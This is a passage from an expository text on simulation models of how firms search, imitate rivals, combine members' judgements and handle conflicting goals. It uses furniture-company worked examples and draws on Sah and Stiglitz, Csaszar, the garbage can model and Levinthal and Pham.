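Firms also learn from their rivals, usually without the rivals' help. In 2000 Jan Rivkin used the NK model to show how complexity protects a successful firm from imitators. Suppose a rival copies each of a leader's 48 choices correctly with probability 0.95. It will make two or three mistakes on average, and has a 9% chance of making none. These mistakes do little harm if the choices are independent, and the rival can correct them one by one, but even a few may ruin the result if the choices are interdependent.

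A firm that copies only some of a better rival's choices can end up worse off, as in the NK model of the furniture maker with three choices. The leader makes furniture to order, sells it online and offers a wide range, which gives a performance of 0.70. A rival that makes furniture to order but sells a narrow range through shops performs at 0.55. If it copies only the online sales, it drops to 0.48, and if it copies only the wide range, it drops to 0.35. It gains only if it copies both, which raises its performance to 0.70.

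Poor copying can also help, as Hart Posen, Jeho Lee and Sangyoon Yi argued in 2013. Suppose the leader is now the firm at 0.55, and a rival sells a narrow range of standard furniture online, which yields 0.40. If the rival copies the leader perfectly, it reaches 0.55, where no single change helps. If it copies the leader's production to order but fails to copy its shops, it reaches only 0.48, but adding a wide range then takes it to 0.70. According to Puranam and colleagues, imperfect imitation can help because the imitator keeps valuable practices that the better firms lack. But if the rival had copied the shops and not the production to order, it would have ended at 0.55 anyway.

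### Learning from a whole industry

Managers often copy a method such as lean production, which consultants, business schools and professional bodies have put together from the experience of many firms. In two simulations from September 2026, Esteve Almirall and Christopher Tucci compare copying such a method with copying a single rival.

In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, firms first improve their own configuration by local search. When they get stuck, they either copy from a successful neighbour or take a practice from a shared catalogue, which lists combinations of choices that recur among high performers. Some firms adopt what they find without evaluating it, while others first estimate how well several candidates would fit their existing choices.

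The catalogue gave no advantage to firms that used it blindly. Firms that checked for fit did better than blind imitators as interdependence rose, but at first they gained about as much from checking pieces of a single rival's configuration as from the catalogue. The catalogue became more useful on larger problems. Checking ideas taken directly from rivals was the best method on 31% of the smallest landscapes, but on only 8%, 6% and 8% at the next three sizes. A firm can get ideas from a rival only where their choices differ, so those ideas soon run out.

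Most of the benefit came from checking about eight candidates, and it remained even with quite large errors of judgement. But the compilers of the catalogue had to see unsuccessful firms as well as successful ones. For example, if 90% of successful furniture makers sell online, but 90% of the failed ones did too, the success of the first group is no reason to copy the practice.

The second simulation, from *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), tracks the variety that such a catalogue draws on. It followed 100 firms, each with 48 yes-or-no choices, over 400 rounds. In the second stage, the paper's measure of diversity among firms fell by 0.140 when firms copied the best rival they could see, and by 0.060 when they chose from a catalogue after checking for fit. The two methods differ in several ways, so the smaller loss may be due as much to the checking as to the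 catalogue. Under both methods, as in March's organisation, learning from others reduced the differences that make such learning useful.

In some runs, the researchers changed the landscape at round 200. A complete change moved at least 98% of firms off their local peaks. On average, it raised the performance of the best configuration any firm eventually found in industries with little diversity, where firms had run out of improvements, and lowered it in diverse ones, where the catalogue had still been useful. Even so, diverse industries that went through a complete change finished above uniform industries whose landscape never changed.

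The catalogue was slow to reflect the change. Fewer than one in twelve of its practices lost support among leading firms, even though the range of benefits the practices offered an adopter had shrunk by more than 40%. In this model, a practice's popularity is a poor guide to whether it still works. The simulations don't show how often real industries make this mistake. Measuring that would require records of both a practice's use and its results after a market had changed.

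### Are colleagues part of the scenery?

The designer never asks why the sofas broke, and treats the packer like the weather, as something that affects her results but has no intentions. Puranam and colleagues found this assumption in every model of mutual adjustment they reviewed. They also point to evidence that people react differently to risks from other people and risks from nature. For example, Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accepted a smaller share of a sum of money when a random device set the share than when someone who stood to gain set it.

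Puranam and colleagues offer two defences. One is that people may learn from colleagues by the same basic process as from nature, but more slowly or with less exploration. A modeller can then represent a designer who suspects the packer and waits a week before changing anything by giving her a lower learning rate. But this defence doesn't cover a designer who keeps using bolts so that the packer can discover that flat boxes work, because she is choosing her action for its effect on what he learns, which no learning rate can represent.

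The other defence is that a firm may be too complicated for its members to keep track of one another. This is plausible for fifty people who know each other mainly through a handbook, but much less so for two people who can phone each other. Puranam and colleagues themselves say that coordinating search would be trivial without limits on communication.

People can sometimes coordinate without knowing that they have a partner. In experiments published in 1956 and 1957, Sidowski and his colleagues gave each of two people two buttons, one that rewarded the other person and one that punished them. Neither knew that the other existed, yet pairs could learn to reward each other. Repeating a choice after a reward and changing it after a punishment would be enough to produce this result. If both punish, both switch to rewarding. If only one punishes, the other switches to punishing, and after that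 round both switch to rewarding.

The same rule fails for the designer and the packer. If exactly one of them is right, both see a failure and both change, so exactly one of them is right every week after that. Sidowski's result therefore shows that people can succeed in some tasks without thinking about a partner, but it doesn't justify the assumption for other tasks. His participants also didn't know they had a partner, whereas employees know they have colleagues. In experiments by Richter and colleagues, people searched longer when they had to explain themselves to a superior, which suggests that employees respond to what others may think of them.

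An experimenter could test the assumption by giving two groups the same sequence of successes and failures, telling one that the results depend partly on a colleague and the other that they depend partly on a machine. If the group told about a colleague waits longer before abandoning an option, a lower learning rate might be enough to fix the models. If its members start to choose actions that would teach or test the colleague, modellers need a different kind of decision-maker.

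Strategic members would also be a problem in March's model, where the organisation benefits from the variety that slow learners preserve, but fast learners know more. If members could choose their speed, they would probably learn fast, and that variety would disappear. March saw a similar conflict over turnover. When the environment is changing, members benefit from a steady flow of newcomers as long as they keep their own jobs, so he expected them to seek tenure for themselves and try to deny it to others.

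## Does the structure of a firm correct its members' errors?

Treating a firm as one person is reasonable if a powerful individual or a stable coalition runs it. Puranam and colleagues think it can also be justified if the firm has settled rules for combining its members' views and people can join or leave without upsetting those rules. But they consider all-powerful chief executives rare, and say it is still largely unknown when organisations search and learn as individuals do.

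In *Neo-Carnegie*, Gavetti, Levinthal and Ocasio (2007) complained that researchers who drew on the Carnegie school had moved away from its interest in how organisations make decisions. Most studied something smaller or larger than the organisation, and they had neglected its structure, which Gavetti, Levinthal and Ocasio called a "forgotten pillar" of the tradition. Structure matters because a firm can make better or worse decisions than any of its members, depending on how it combines their judgements.

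### One signature or two?

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how a firm's structure can correct its members' errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) and a sequel, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). In their models, everyone in the firm wants the same thing, but people make mistakes and tell one another only "yes" or "no".

Suppose the managers of a furniture company review designs for new sofas. A good design earns $1 million and a bad one loses $1 million. Each manager approves 80% of the good designs and 30% of the bad ones, and their errors are independent.

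Suppose each manager independently approves 80% of good designs and 30% of bad ones. In a hierarchy of two, a junior manager passes designs to a senior one, and the firm makes only those that both approve. It accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the good designs and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the bad ones. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, either manager can approve a design alone. The firm then misses a good design only if both reject it, so it accepts 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of the good designs, but also 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the bad ones. A committee of three that decides by majority accepts 89.6% of the good designs and 21.6% of the bad ones.

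The table shows what the firm earns from 100 designs, before the cost of reviewing them.

| Who must approve | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted | Profit if 90 are good | Profit if 50 are good | Profit if 20 are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 80% | 30% | $69.0m | $25.0m | −$8.0m |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | $81.3m | $22.5m | −$21.6m |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | $78.5m | $34.0m | $0.6m |
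| Both of two | 64% | 9% | $56.7m | $27.5m | $5.6m |

The two-person hierarchy accepts fewer bad designs than a single manager (errors of commission) but rejects more good ones (errors of omission). The two-person polyarchy does the reverse, and only the committee reduces both kinds of error.

The best structure depends on how much the firm could lose on bad designs compared with what it could earn on good ones:

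β = (share of bad designs × loss on each) ÷ (share of good designs × profit on each)

Among these four structures, the polyarchy is best if β is below about 0.22, the hierarchy is best if β is above about 2.03, and the committee is best in between. β is 4 if half the designs are good but a bad one loses $4 million, and also if only 20 in 100 are good and the stakes are equal. In both cases, the firm should require both signatures. Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is the best rule for a committee when β is 1 and its members make both kinds of error equally often.

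*The Efficiency of Mediocrity* (Kretschmer and Jaspersen, 2020) calls it surprising that the best structure can be more permissive than a hierarchy and stricter than a polyarchy, but the committee in the table is already an example.

The committee needs more reviews than the hierarchy because all three of its members review every design. In the hierarchy, the senior manager reviews only the designs the junior one has approved, which is 55 in 100 if half are good. For 100 designs, the hierarchy therefore needs 155 reviews and the committee needs 300. Before review costs, the committee earns $6.5 million more on those designs, so it is more profitable than the hierarchy only if a review costs less than about $45,000.

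### When everyone makes the same mistake

A committee can correct its members' errors only if the members make different errors. Suppose that for half of the designs, all three members rely on the same sales forecast and reach the same verdict, which is as reliable as one manager's. If 50 of the 100 designs are good, the committee earns $29.5 million instead of $34 million, which halves its advantage over a single manager.

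Adding members doesn't remove the errors that come from a shared forecast. Eleven independent managers who decided by majority would accept 99% of the good designs and only 8% of the bad ones. If they shared a forecast half the time, they would accept 19% of the bad ones. Adding more managers could not bring this below 15%, because in half of all cases they would all vote the same way and accept 30% of the bad designs.

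Colleagues may come to think alike even if each reviews a design alone. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that socialisation can reduce the diversity of nominally independent people. In March's model of learning from a handbook, members eventually agree about everything, so a committee of them would decide no better than any one member. In a hierarchy, the senior manager may also review a design less carefully because they know a colleague has already approved it.

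### A test on mutual funds

To test these predictions, researchers need to know what a firm rejected as well as what it accepted, and few firms keep such records. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, avoided this problem by studying mutual funds, which must report their holdings every quarter. He examined more than 150,000 decisions by 609 funds.

He used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds into those with one manager, those with several managers who each bought shares independently, and those whose managers had to agree. If a description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, he assumed they had to agree. He counted a share as good if its return over the next quarter at least matched the average for all the shares the fund could have bought. Buying a bad share was an error of commission, and failing to buy a good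 one was an error of omission. He adjusted his error measures to compare funds that held different numbers of shares and chose from different lists.

As Csaszar predicted, funds whose managers had to agree bought fewer shares, made fewer errors of commission and made more errors of omission than funds whose managers acted alone. But these differences did not affect the funds' returns, which surprised him.

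This makes sense if the managers could hardly tell good shares from bad. Suppose each manager approves half of all shares, whatever their quality, and chooses from 50 good and 50 bad ones. Two managers who have to agree will buy 12.5 of each on average, and two who can each buy without the other's approval will buy 37.5 of each. The second pair makes three times as many errors of commission, but half the shares in either portfolio are good. Csaszar's study is therefore good evidence that requiring agreement makes a group reject more, and weaker evidence that a firm can raise its profits by choosing the right structure.

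Quotas may also explain some of the difference in how many shares the funds bought. In one fund he classed as decentralised, three firms each picked a quota of ten shares. Fund companies also choose their own structures, and a cautious company might both require agreement and hire managers who buy little.

Other studies of funds have compared teams with individuals, with conflicting results. Patel and Sarkissian (2012), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, traced the conflict to two standard databases, which recorded different management structures for an average of 20% of funds a year. Using the data they considered better, they found that teams earned higher risk-adjusted returns than single managers. This doesn't contradict Csaszar's main result, which compares two kinds of team.

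A fund's structure may also affect what its managers look at. According to *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry*, centralised funds favoured companies that investors can judge from hard information, such as published accounts, while decentralised funds favoured companies where soft information, such as an impression of the people in charge, matters more. Each type of fund did better than the other with the companies it favoured. A manager who has to convince colleagues can do so more easily with a balance sheet than with a hunch. If structure does affect what managers look at, the 80% and 30% in the sofa example would change with it, as Sah and Stiglitz recognised in their 1986 paper.

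### Should the firm just ask its expert?

Felipe Csaszar and J. P. Eggers compared voting, averaging people's opinions, and delegating the decision to one person. Voting and averaging can lead to different choices. For example, three directors can vote for one division although they rate another higher on average. A firm that delegates does whatever its chosen expert recommends.

Puranam and colleagues report that delegation did best in this model only if members had different expertise, the firm knew who had it, and the firm's knowledge suited its environment. Knowing who has the expertise is a demanding condition. If one manager judges 90% of designs correctly, two others judge 60% each, and their errors are independent, a majority of the three is right 79% of the time. The firm does better by delegating to one manager only if it picks the most accurate one more than 64% of the time.

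Who reviews alternatives first can matter too. *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures* (2005) shows that if a two-person hierarchy has to pick the best of several alternatives and its members can't communicate, the more accurate one should screen first. If the hierarchy accepts or rejects each alternative separately, the order doesn't affect the result.

### Deciding well and learning well

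A firm's structure also determines which cases its members learn from. In the sofa hierarchy, half of the designs that reach the junior manager are good, compared with 73% of those that reach the senior manager. Puranam and colleagues describe a 2013 paper in which Michael Christensen and Thorbjørn Knudsen modelled managers who become better judges with practice. A manager who sees only what others have already screened may learn standards that would be wrong elsewhere in the firm. If the senior manager took over the first review, she might approve too many designs because she was used to seeing mostly good ones.

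A strict firm also gets fewer results to learn from. If 50 of 100 sofa designs are good, the hierarchy makes 36.5 of the 100 designs on average and the polyarchy makes 73.5. The hierarchy earns more, but it never finds out that 18 of the designs it rejected were good. Its managers may therefore keep undervaluing a style that would have sold well, just as head office in the bandit model never learns that it dropped a good division after a bad year.

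Practice improves people's judgment in some settings but not all. Puranam and colleagues conclude from psychological research that it helps when the same signs keep their meaning, feedback is quick and clear, and people see many similar cases. A bank that reviews thousands of credit-card applications is much closer to these conditions than a furniture company that launches two sofas a year.

Learning is harder still if one person makes a decision and another carries it out. In a model by Lee and Puranam, a superior chooses a strategy, and a subordinate sometimes does something else without the superior knowing. Suppose one sales pitch works on 80% of customers and another on 20%, but 30% of the time the salesman uses the pitch his superior didn't choose. His superior will see success rates of 62% and 38%, and will need many more results to be sure which pitch is better. Lee and Puranam therefore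 argue that a firm should insist on precise execution even when it doesn't know whether its strategy is right. A superior who can ask the salesman which pitch he used has less need for this rule.

### Fallible managers on a landscape

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, managers judge each project separately, but in the NK model the value of a change depends on what the firm already does. Knudsen and Levinthal (2007) combined this dependence with errors in judging alternatives and compared firms with different structures.

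When the furniture maker was stuck at 0.55, errors of 0.10 led it to approve online sales half the time, which let it reach the best configuration. Two managers with such errors approve online sales a quarter of the time if both must agree, and three-quarters of the time if either can act alone. The second arrangement, a polyarchy, therefore tends to leave a poor peak sooner.

The polyarchy is also more likely to leave a good configuration. With errors of 0.15, it would give up the best configuration for the one at 0.60 three-quarters of the time, while the hierarchy would do so a quarter of the time.

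Baumann and Martignoni (2011) found that a slight bias in favour of innovation can improve long-run results by increasing exploration. A firm can get a similar effect from unbiased managers by letting any one of them approve a change.

### Dividing the search

In a larger firm, departments usually control different choices, and a superior coordinates them. Suppose the furniture maker's production department decides whether to make furniture to order, while its sales department decides whether to sell online and whether to offer a wide range. Each department changes one choice at a time and considers only its own result. The sales result counts twice in the firm's performance because sales controls two of the three choices.

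| Configuration | Production's result | Sales' result | Firm's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To order, shops, narrow range | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| To order, online, narrow range | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| To order, online, wide range | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard, online, wide range | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The firm starts in the first row, on a local peak. The sales department moves online because this improves its own result, although production's result falls by more than half. Sales then widens the range, which brings the firm's performance to 0.70. A sales manager whose pay depended on the whole firm's performance would have refused to move online. But production can now raise its own result to 0.90 by no longer producing to order, which lowers the firm's performance to 0.60.

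Jan Rivkin and Nicolaj Siggelkow examined this question in a series of models that began in 2003. According to a summary by Puranam and colleagues, incentives that make departments consider one another's results prevent them from doing harm, but also make the firm more likely to settle too early on a local peak.

In the same year, Siggelkow and Levinthal suggested temporary decentralisation to get both benefits. The departments search separately for a while, and then the firm brings their decisions back under one authority. In the example, head office would take over after sales had moved online and would then refuse production's last change. Siggelkow and Levinthal found that this sequence gave the best long-term performance when activities across the firm strongly affected one another.

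A firm can also have its departments propose changes for head office to combine, instead of dividing the search temporarily. Siggelkow and Rivkin compared several such arrangements in 2005. Head office can block harmful changes, but it can choose only from what the departments send it. If sales proposed moving online, head office would see performance falling to 0.48 and refuse, so the firm would stay at 0.55.

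The superior's incentives also affect how well this works. *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026) simulates a chief executive who combines proposals from three department heads paid for short-term results. The firm did best when the chief executive looked no further ahead than the department heads did, and worst when the chief executive looked furthest ahead. This contradicts the usual advice to reward chief executives for long-term results, though it comes from a single model.

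Managers choosing a firm's structure also have limited knowledge, and they may learn little from the firm's results. In a 2009 model, Siggelkow and Rivkin found that changes within departments can hide the effect of the structure above them. If a company reorganises by product and its profits rise, the cause may be the new structure or something its departments learned afterwards. *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture* suggests that whether managers can find a good design depends on how the firm's activities are connected, particularly whether the connections form a hierarchy.

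### Shops that copy one another

The head office of a chain of shops or hotels usually wants its branches to be alike as well as successful. In *Conformity*, Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2025) simulated a chain of five units, each making four yes-or-no choices, in very similar markets. They measured uniformity from 0 to 1. Units choosing at random would score about 0.17.

When unit managers cared only about their own results, the chain had to choose between performance and uniformity. With head office in charge, performance averaged 85% of the best possible and uniformity averaged 0.74. When the unit managers made the decisions, performance rose to 92%, but uniformity fell to 0.26 because the managers settled on different peaks.

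The researchers then had the managers give equal weight to performance and to matching what they had seen other managers do. When the managers formed a circle and each learned what one other was doing, performance reached 95%. When they all followed one central manager, uniformity reached 0.76, and performance was still better than under head office. Copying helps here because one shop's discovery will probably work in another. Copying would weaken a committee of the same managers, because they would tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

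Letting unit managers decide probably looks better in this model because its head office searches so poorly. The units send head office randomly chosen changes, and it considers at most four combinations of them at a time, so one bad change can spoil a whole combination. With more units, performance fell when head office decided but not when the unit managers did, as we would expect if larger combinations are more likely to contain a bad change.

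The gain in uniformity also depended on the units having little effect on one another. When one unit's choices affected others' results, self-governing managers who copied one another reached a uniformity of at most 0.65, compared with 0.74 under head office. The gain also disappeared when the units' markets were less similar or when managers cared less about matching their colleagues. A hotel chain with branches in both airports and ski resorts would therefore have less reason to expect its managers to converge without instructions.

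## How can a firm be modelled when its members want different things?

In Sah and Stiglitz's models, managers make mistakes but all want the same thing for the firm. Cyert and March instead saw the firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree on its goals, and asked how it can still make decisions.

### Goals that take turns

In a furniture company, for example, the sales department wants low prices and a wide range, the production department wants low costs and long runs of the same sofa, and head office wants profit. Cyert and March argued that each department pursues its own target. A target only has to be met, so a company can often meet several at once, which it couldn't do if every department insisted on the best possible result.

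Managers also deal with conflicting goals one at a time. If the company loses orders in the spring, it widens its product range. If costs exceed their target in the autumn, it narrows the range. Nobody has to work out how many lost orders would justify a dollar of extra cost. *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* cites a 2008 study by Henrich Greve that found a similar pattern among insurance companies. Those below their size targets grew faster, especially if they had met their profit goals. They may have turned to growth once profit was no longer a worry, but profitable companies can also better afford to grow.

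Organisational slack, or spare resources, makes conflicts easier to live with. *The Behavioral Firm and Its Internal Game* (De Vries, 1999) puts this part of the theory into equations. In the model, production has a target for unit cost, sales has a target for the quantity sold, and central management sets the price to reach a profit target. The two departments cut their slack when they miss their targets and let it grow when they beat them.

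Suppose the company sells 1,000 sofas at $500 each, and each costs $400 to make, so it earns $100,000. The sales department has a target of 1,100 sofas and asks for a price of $480 to reach it. Profit would fall to $88,000, below head office's target of $95,000. But if production could save $10 a sofa by cutting slack, profit would be $99,000 and both targets could be met. If production has no slack left, either head office or the sales department has to accept missing its target.

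Most later models left out this conflict. Levinthal and Pham (2024) point out in *Bringing Politics Back In* that researchers developed the Carnegie school's ideas about search and learning much further than its ideas about politics. They find this puzzling because March did early work on both.

Modellers also have a technical reason to assume a single measure of performance. A hill climber must be able to tell which of two options is better, and with two goals this may not be clear. If one project yields $100 million and two units of social benefit, and another yields $200 million and one unit, neither is better on both counts. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2002 that a firm can't maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. Assuming one measure let modellers study search without first deciding how a firm makes such comparisons.

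### The garbage can

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, went further than the coalition view and dropped even the assumption that departments have stable goals. Drawing mainly on studies of universities, they described "organised anarchies", whose members have vague and inconsistent preferences, don't understand how the organisation's processes work, and come and go from one decision to the next.

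In the garbage can model, four streams flow through the organisation more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice, such as a contract to sign or a post to fill. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. A solution can come before its problem. For instance, an employee who wants the firm to buy a computer may look for a problem it could solve.

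Their computer program follows ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Each problem takes a certain amount of energy to solve. Together, the participants supply 5.5 units of energy per period, of which only 60%, or 3.3 units, is effective. The firm makes a choice once the effective energy spent on it at least equals the total required by the problems attached to it. In each period, the program sends every participant and every problem to whichever open choice seems closest to being made.

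Suppose the furniture company has to decide whether to renew the lease on its showroom. Three problems become attached to this choice: late deliveries, a quarrel over bonuses and a shortage of parking. Each needs 2.2 units of energy, so the choice needs 6.6. After one week, the participants have spent 3.3 units on it. In the second week, the company also has to choose a new van. Nothing is attached to that choice yet, so it looks closer to being made, and the program moves all three problems and all ten participants to it. The lease now has no problems attached, so the company renews it without solving any of them, which Cohen and colleagues call a decision by flight.

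If no other choice comes up in the third week, everyone stays with the van. Another week's energy brings the total to 6.6, so the company chooses a van and solves all three problems, which is called a decision by resolution. A decision by oversight happens when a choice comes up while the problems are attached to other choices, and the company makes it before any problem attaches to it.

An access structure determines which problems can attach to which choices. In an unsegmented structure, any problem can attach to any choice. In a hierarchical one, important problems can attach to many choices, and important choices are open only to important problems. In a specialised one, each problem can attach to only one choice. Cohen and colleagues used the same three patterns for participants' access to choices. They ran 324 simulations with different structures, amounts of work, distributions of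 energy among participants and orders of arrival.

On average, the organisation made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. The table shows the share of completed choices that solved at least one problem.

| Energy needed per problem | Unsegmented access | Hierarchical access | Specialised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| 2.2 | 4% | 27% | 60% |
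| 3.3 | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Even when each problem needed only 1.1 units of energy, and participants had three times the energy required to solve them all, 45% of choices solved no problems. Specialised access made resolution more common because problems could not move to other choices, but it also left problems unattached to any choice for longer.

Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. In organisations with some form of hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that came up early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones. Participants and problems also tended to move together from choice to choice, so people kept meeting the same problems.

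### Did the program match the theory?

With unsegmented access, the share of choices that solved problems rose from 4% to 35% when each problem became harder. This is odd because the theory predicts that overloaded organisations solve less, and it suggests that some results depend on details of the program.

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and concluded that it was incompatible with the theory. The theory describes independent streams that meet partly by chance, but the simulated participants and problems moved together. In the furniture company, if everyone can go anywhere and uses the same rule, they all leave the lease decision for the van decision in the same week. The company then renews the lease with no problems attached and nobody present, because the program still counts the energy spent the week before.

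The program doesn't contain separate solutions either. It represents them only by the 60% of energy that becomes effective energy, so it can't simulate an employee who arrives with a computer and looks for a use for it.

Olsen replied that the critics had too narrow an idea of good political science. He also defended the way participants and problems move, saying it conveys how members of an organisation keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi (2008) accepted the technical criticism in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They argued that the modeller shouldn't build this pattern into the model if it is meant to be a finding.

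Their own version has separate participants, choices, solutions and problems that move at random over a grid. When a participant, a choice and a solution meet on a square without a problem, they produce a decision by oversight. If a problem is there too, the participants solve it only if they have enough energy, given how good the solution is. Five of the eight original findings held, including that decisions rarely solve problems, that participants keep meeting the same problems, and that important choices are less likely to solve problems. The three that did not hold include the finding that organisations solve important problems first.

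The best-known finding survives, but this is less impressive than it seems because random movement builds in much of the result, just as the original program built in the lockstep. Fioretti and Lomi explain that oversight is common because three things are more likely to meet by chance than four. If a fifth of the squares contain a problem, about four in five meetings of the other three will happen without one. Researchers would have to follow problems through an actual organisation to find out how often real decisions solve nothing.

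In a later version of the garbage can model, Fioretti and Lomi (2010), in *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice*, let members hand difficult problems to colleagues and found that this didn't necessarily harm the organisation. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, treated problems, people and solutions as queues that the model matches at random. When managers had to approve decisions, the number of problems solved varied more.

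In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) gave groups of four people a smaller version of the task, with eight choices and sixteen problems. Most people followed the program's rule and worked on whatever seemed closest to finished. Some behaved differently, which helped the groups coordinate but made it harder for them to learn together. If all four people pick the same choice, they may spend more energy on it than it needs.

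Knudsen and colleagues also point out that the participants in the original program have no conflicting interests. They would all do best by solving as many problems as possible, and they fail because they can't coordinate. The garbage can model therefore represents confusion more than conflict, and it can't show what happens when one department gains at another's expense.

### Power that follows success

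Levinthal and Pham's model includes conflicts between members' goals. Their simulated company has three divisions in different markets, each with seven yes-or-no policies. The company as a whole also sets a policy that all divisions share, such as which core technology to invest in, and chooses how to judge them, such as by growth or profit. A division in a young market, for example, will usually look better when judged by growth.

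A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the divisions' goals conflict. The computer draws the payoffs of a division's policies between δ/2 and 1 under the yardstick that suits it, and between 0 and 1 − δ/2 under the other. If δ is 0, both ranges run from 0 to 1, so the yardstick makes no systematic difference. If δ is 1, the ranges are 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, so a division always does at least as well under the yardstick that suits it as under the other.

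Each period has three steps.

1. Each division considers changing one of its policies, and makes the change if its own result improves.
2. The company reviews either the shared policy or the yardstick.
3. Each division supports the option that would give it the better result with its present policies. Its vote counts in proportion to its share of the company's total performance, and the more powerful side wins.

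A division's performance is its result multiplied by the size of its market. Successful divisions therefore gain power, which they can use to keep the strategy that made them successful. Some evidence supports linking power to resources. In 1974 Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik found that the best predictor of a university department's power was its share of outside grants and contracts.

Levinthal and Pham compared this political company with one whose leader picks the option that gives the highest total performance under the divisions' current policies. The leader-run company performed better when markets were stable. Politics tended to preserve the company's initial yardstick. When δ was above 0.5, a randomly chosen initial yardstick survived about 85% of the time.

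The researchers then let one division's market grow, and politics did better as long as the conflict was low to moderate. A simplified example shows why. Two divisions have markets of size 1 and prefer the present yardstick, while the third has a growing market and prefers the other one. All three have adapted their policies to the present yardstick, so if the firm switched, each would at first earn 0.1 less than it would after adapting.

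With moderate conflict, an adapted division earns 0.8 per unit of market size under the yardstick that suits it and 0.6 under the other. The old divisions have a combined power of 1.6, so the growing division outvotes them once its size times 0.6 exceeds 1.6, at a size of about 2.7. The leader switches only when the growing division's size exceeds 6, because a switch would immediately lower each old division's result from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the growing division's by only 0.1 per unit of size.

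| Conflict | Result under suitable yardstick | Result under unsuitable yardstick | Size at which politics brings change | Size at which the leader changes | Size at which change pays in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 6 | 2 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

When conflict is strong, the order reverses. By the current measure of success, the growing division looks so unsuccessful that it gets little power, even when its market is several times larger than the others'. The leader therefore sees a large gain from switching and acts sooner.

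The full simulations gave a similar result. When δ was below 0.4, the leader didn't change strategy until the divisions that wanted a change had more than 75% of the company's market, while under politics 60–65% was enough. With δ between 0 and 0.3, politics brought change about 35 to 48 periods earlier. Once δ rose above about 0.5, the leader did better than politics. Giving each division an equal vote worked much worse than either method, because two small divisions could outvote a huge one.

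A division can also come to support a yardstick that doesn't suit it. In the example, if the two yardsticks differed by only 0.05 after adaptation, the growing division would at first lose by switching, so it would vote against the switch. When Levinthal and Pham stopped the divisions from adapting their policies, politics did worse than the leader at every level of conflict.

So politics helps in this model because it counteracts the leader's short-sightedness. A leader who gave the divisions time to adapt before judging the new yardstick would switch at a size of about 2 in both rows of the table, before politics brought any change. The model gives good reason to doubt that companies without internal politics always adapt faster, but it doesn't show that companies should encourage politics.

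### Searching with two goals

Levinthal and Pham's leader adds up the divisions' results, which is easy when all the results are in the same units. A firm that cares about both profit and pollution needs another way to decide whether a change is an improvement.

One cautious rule is to accept a change only if it harms none of the firm's goals. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, found that firms with many goals can get caught in a status quo trap. Suppose a firm has twelve possible changes, and each is equally likely to help or harm any given goal, independently of the others. With one goal, the firm will almost certainly find an acceptable change. With five, each change has a 1 in 32 chance of harming none of them, and the firm has a 68% chance of having to reject all twelve. Ethiraj and Levinthal argue that managers can therefore direct people better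 by stating only some of the firm's goals.

*Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives*, a manuscript from June 2026, compares five other rules. Its simulated firms each make twelve choices, and every combination of choices has a profit score and a social score.

| Rule | What the firm tries to improve |
|---|---|
| Maximize | profit only |
| Combine | the sum of the two scores |
| Alternate | one score until it gets stuck, then the other |
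| Penalize | profit, minus any shortfall below a social target |
| Satisfice | the social score until it reaches a target, then profit |

Firms that maximized profit ended with the highest average profit and the lowest average social score. Those that combined the scores came closest to doing well on both. This ranking held whether the two scores tended to rise together or to conflict, and whether the choices were loosely or tightly connected.

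Alternating firms had worse final results on average than combining ones, but they were good at discovering alternatives. For example, the furniture maker in the NK model makes furniture to order and sells a narrow range through shops. Its profit is 0.55, and no single change would raise it. Suppose its social score is 0.30, and selling online as well would raise this to 0.35 but lower profit to 0.48. A firm that adds the scores refuses, because the total would fall from 0.85 to 0.83. An alternating firm accepts if it is currently working on its social score. When it can't improve that score any further, it turns to profit and widens its range, which raises profit to 0.70. If its social score is now 0.32, it does better on both goals than at the start.

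But the firm then works on its social score again and goes back to a narrow range, before returning to a wide one when it next works on profit. An alternating firm can cycle like this forever unless it remembers the best combination and decides to keep it.

In every setting tested, alternating firms had more than a 50% chance of finding, at some point, a combination at least as good on both scores as the one the profit maximizer settled on. Half of the alternating firms are certain to do so, because they start with profit and follow the maximizer's path to the same peak. The comparison also favours firms that keep moving, since the maximizer stops at its first peak. A firm that pursued only profit might do as well if it sometimes accepted a temporary loss. The study therefore shows that a second goal can get a firm off a poor peak, but not that social goals are better at this than other reasons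 to explore.

Alternating between goals has a practical advantage over combining them, however, because the furniture maker only has to know whether a change reduces pollution, not how many dollars a tonne of pollution is worth. This is close to what Cyert and March described, and it makes attending to one goal at a time look less like poor reasoning.

### Bargaining, concealment and changing preferences

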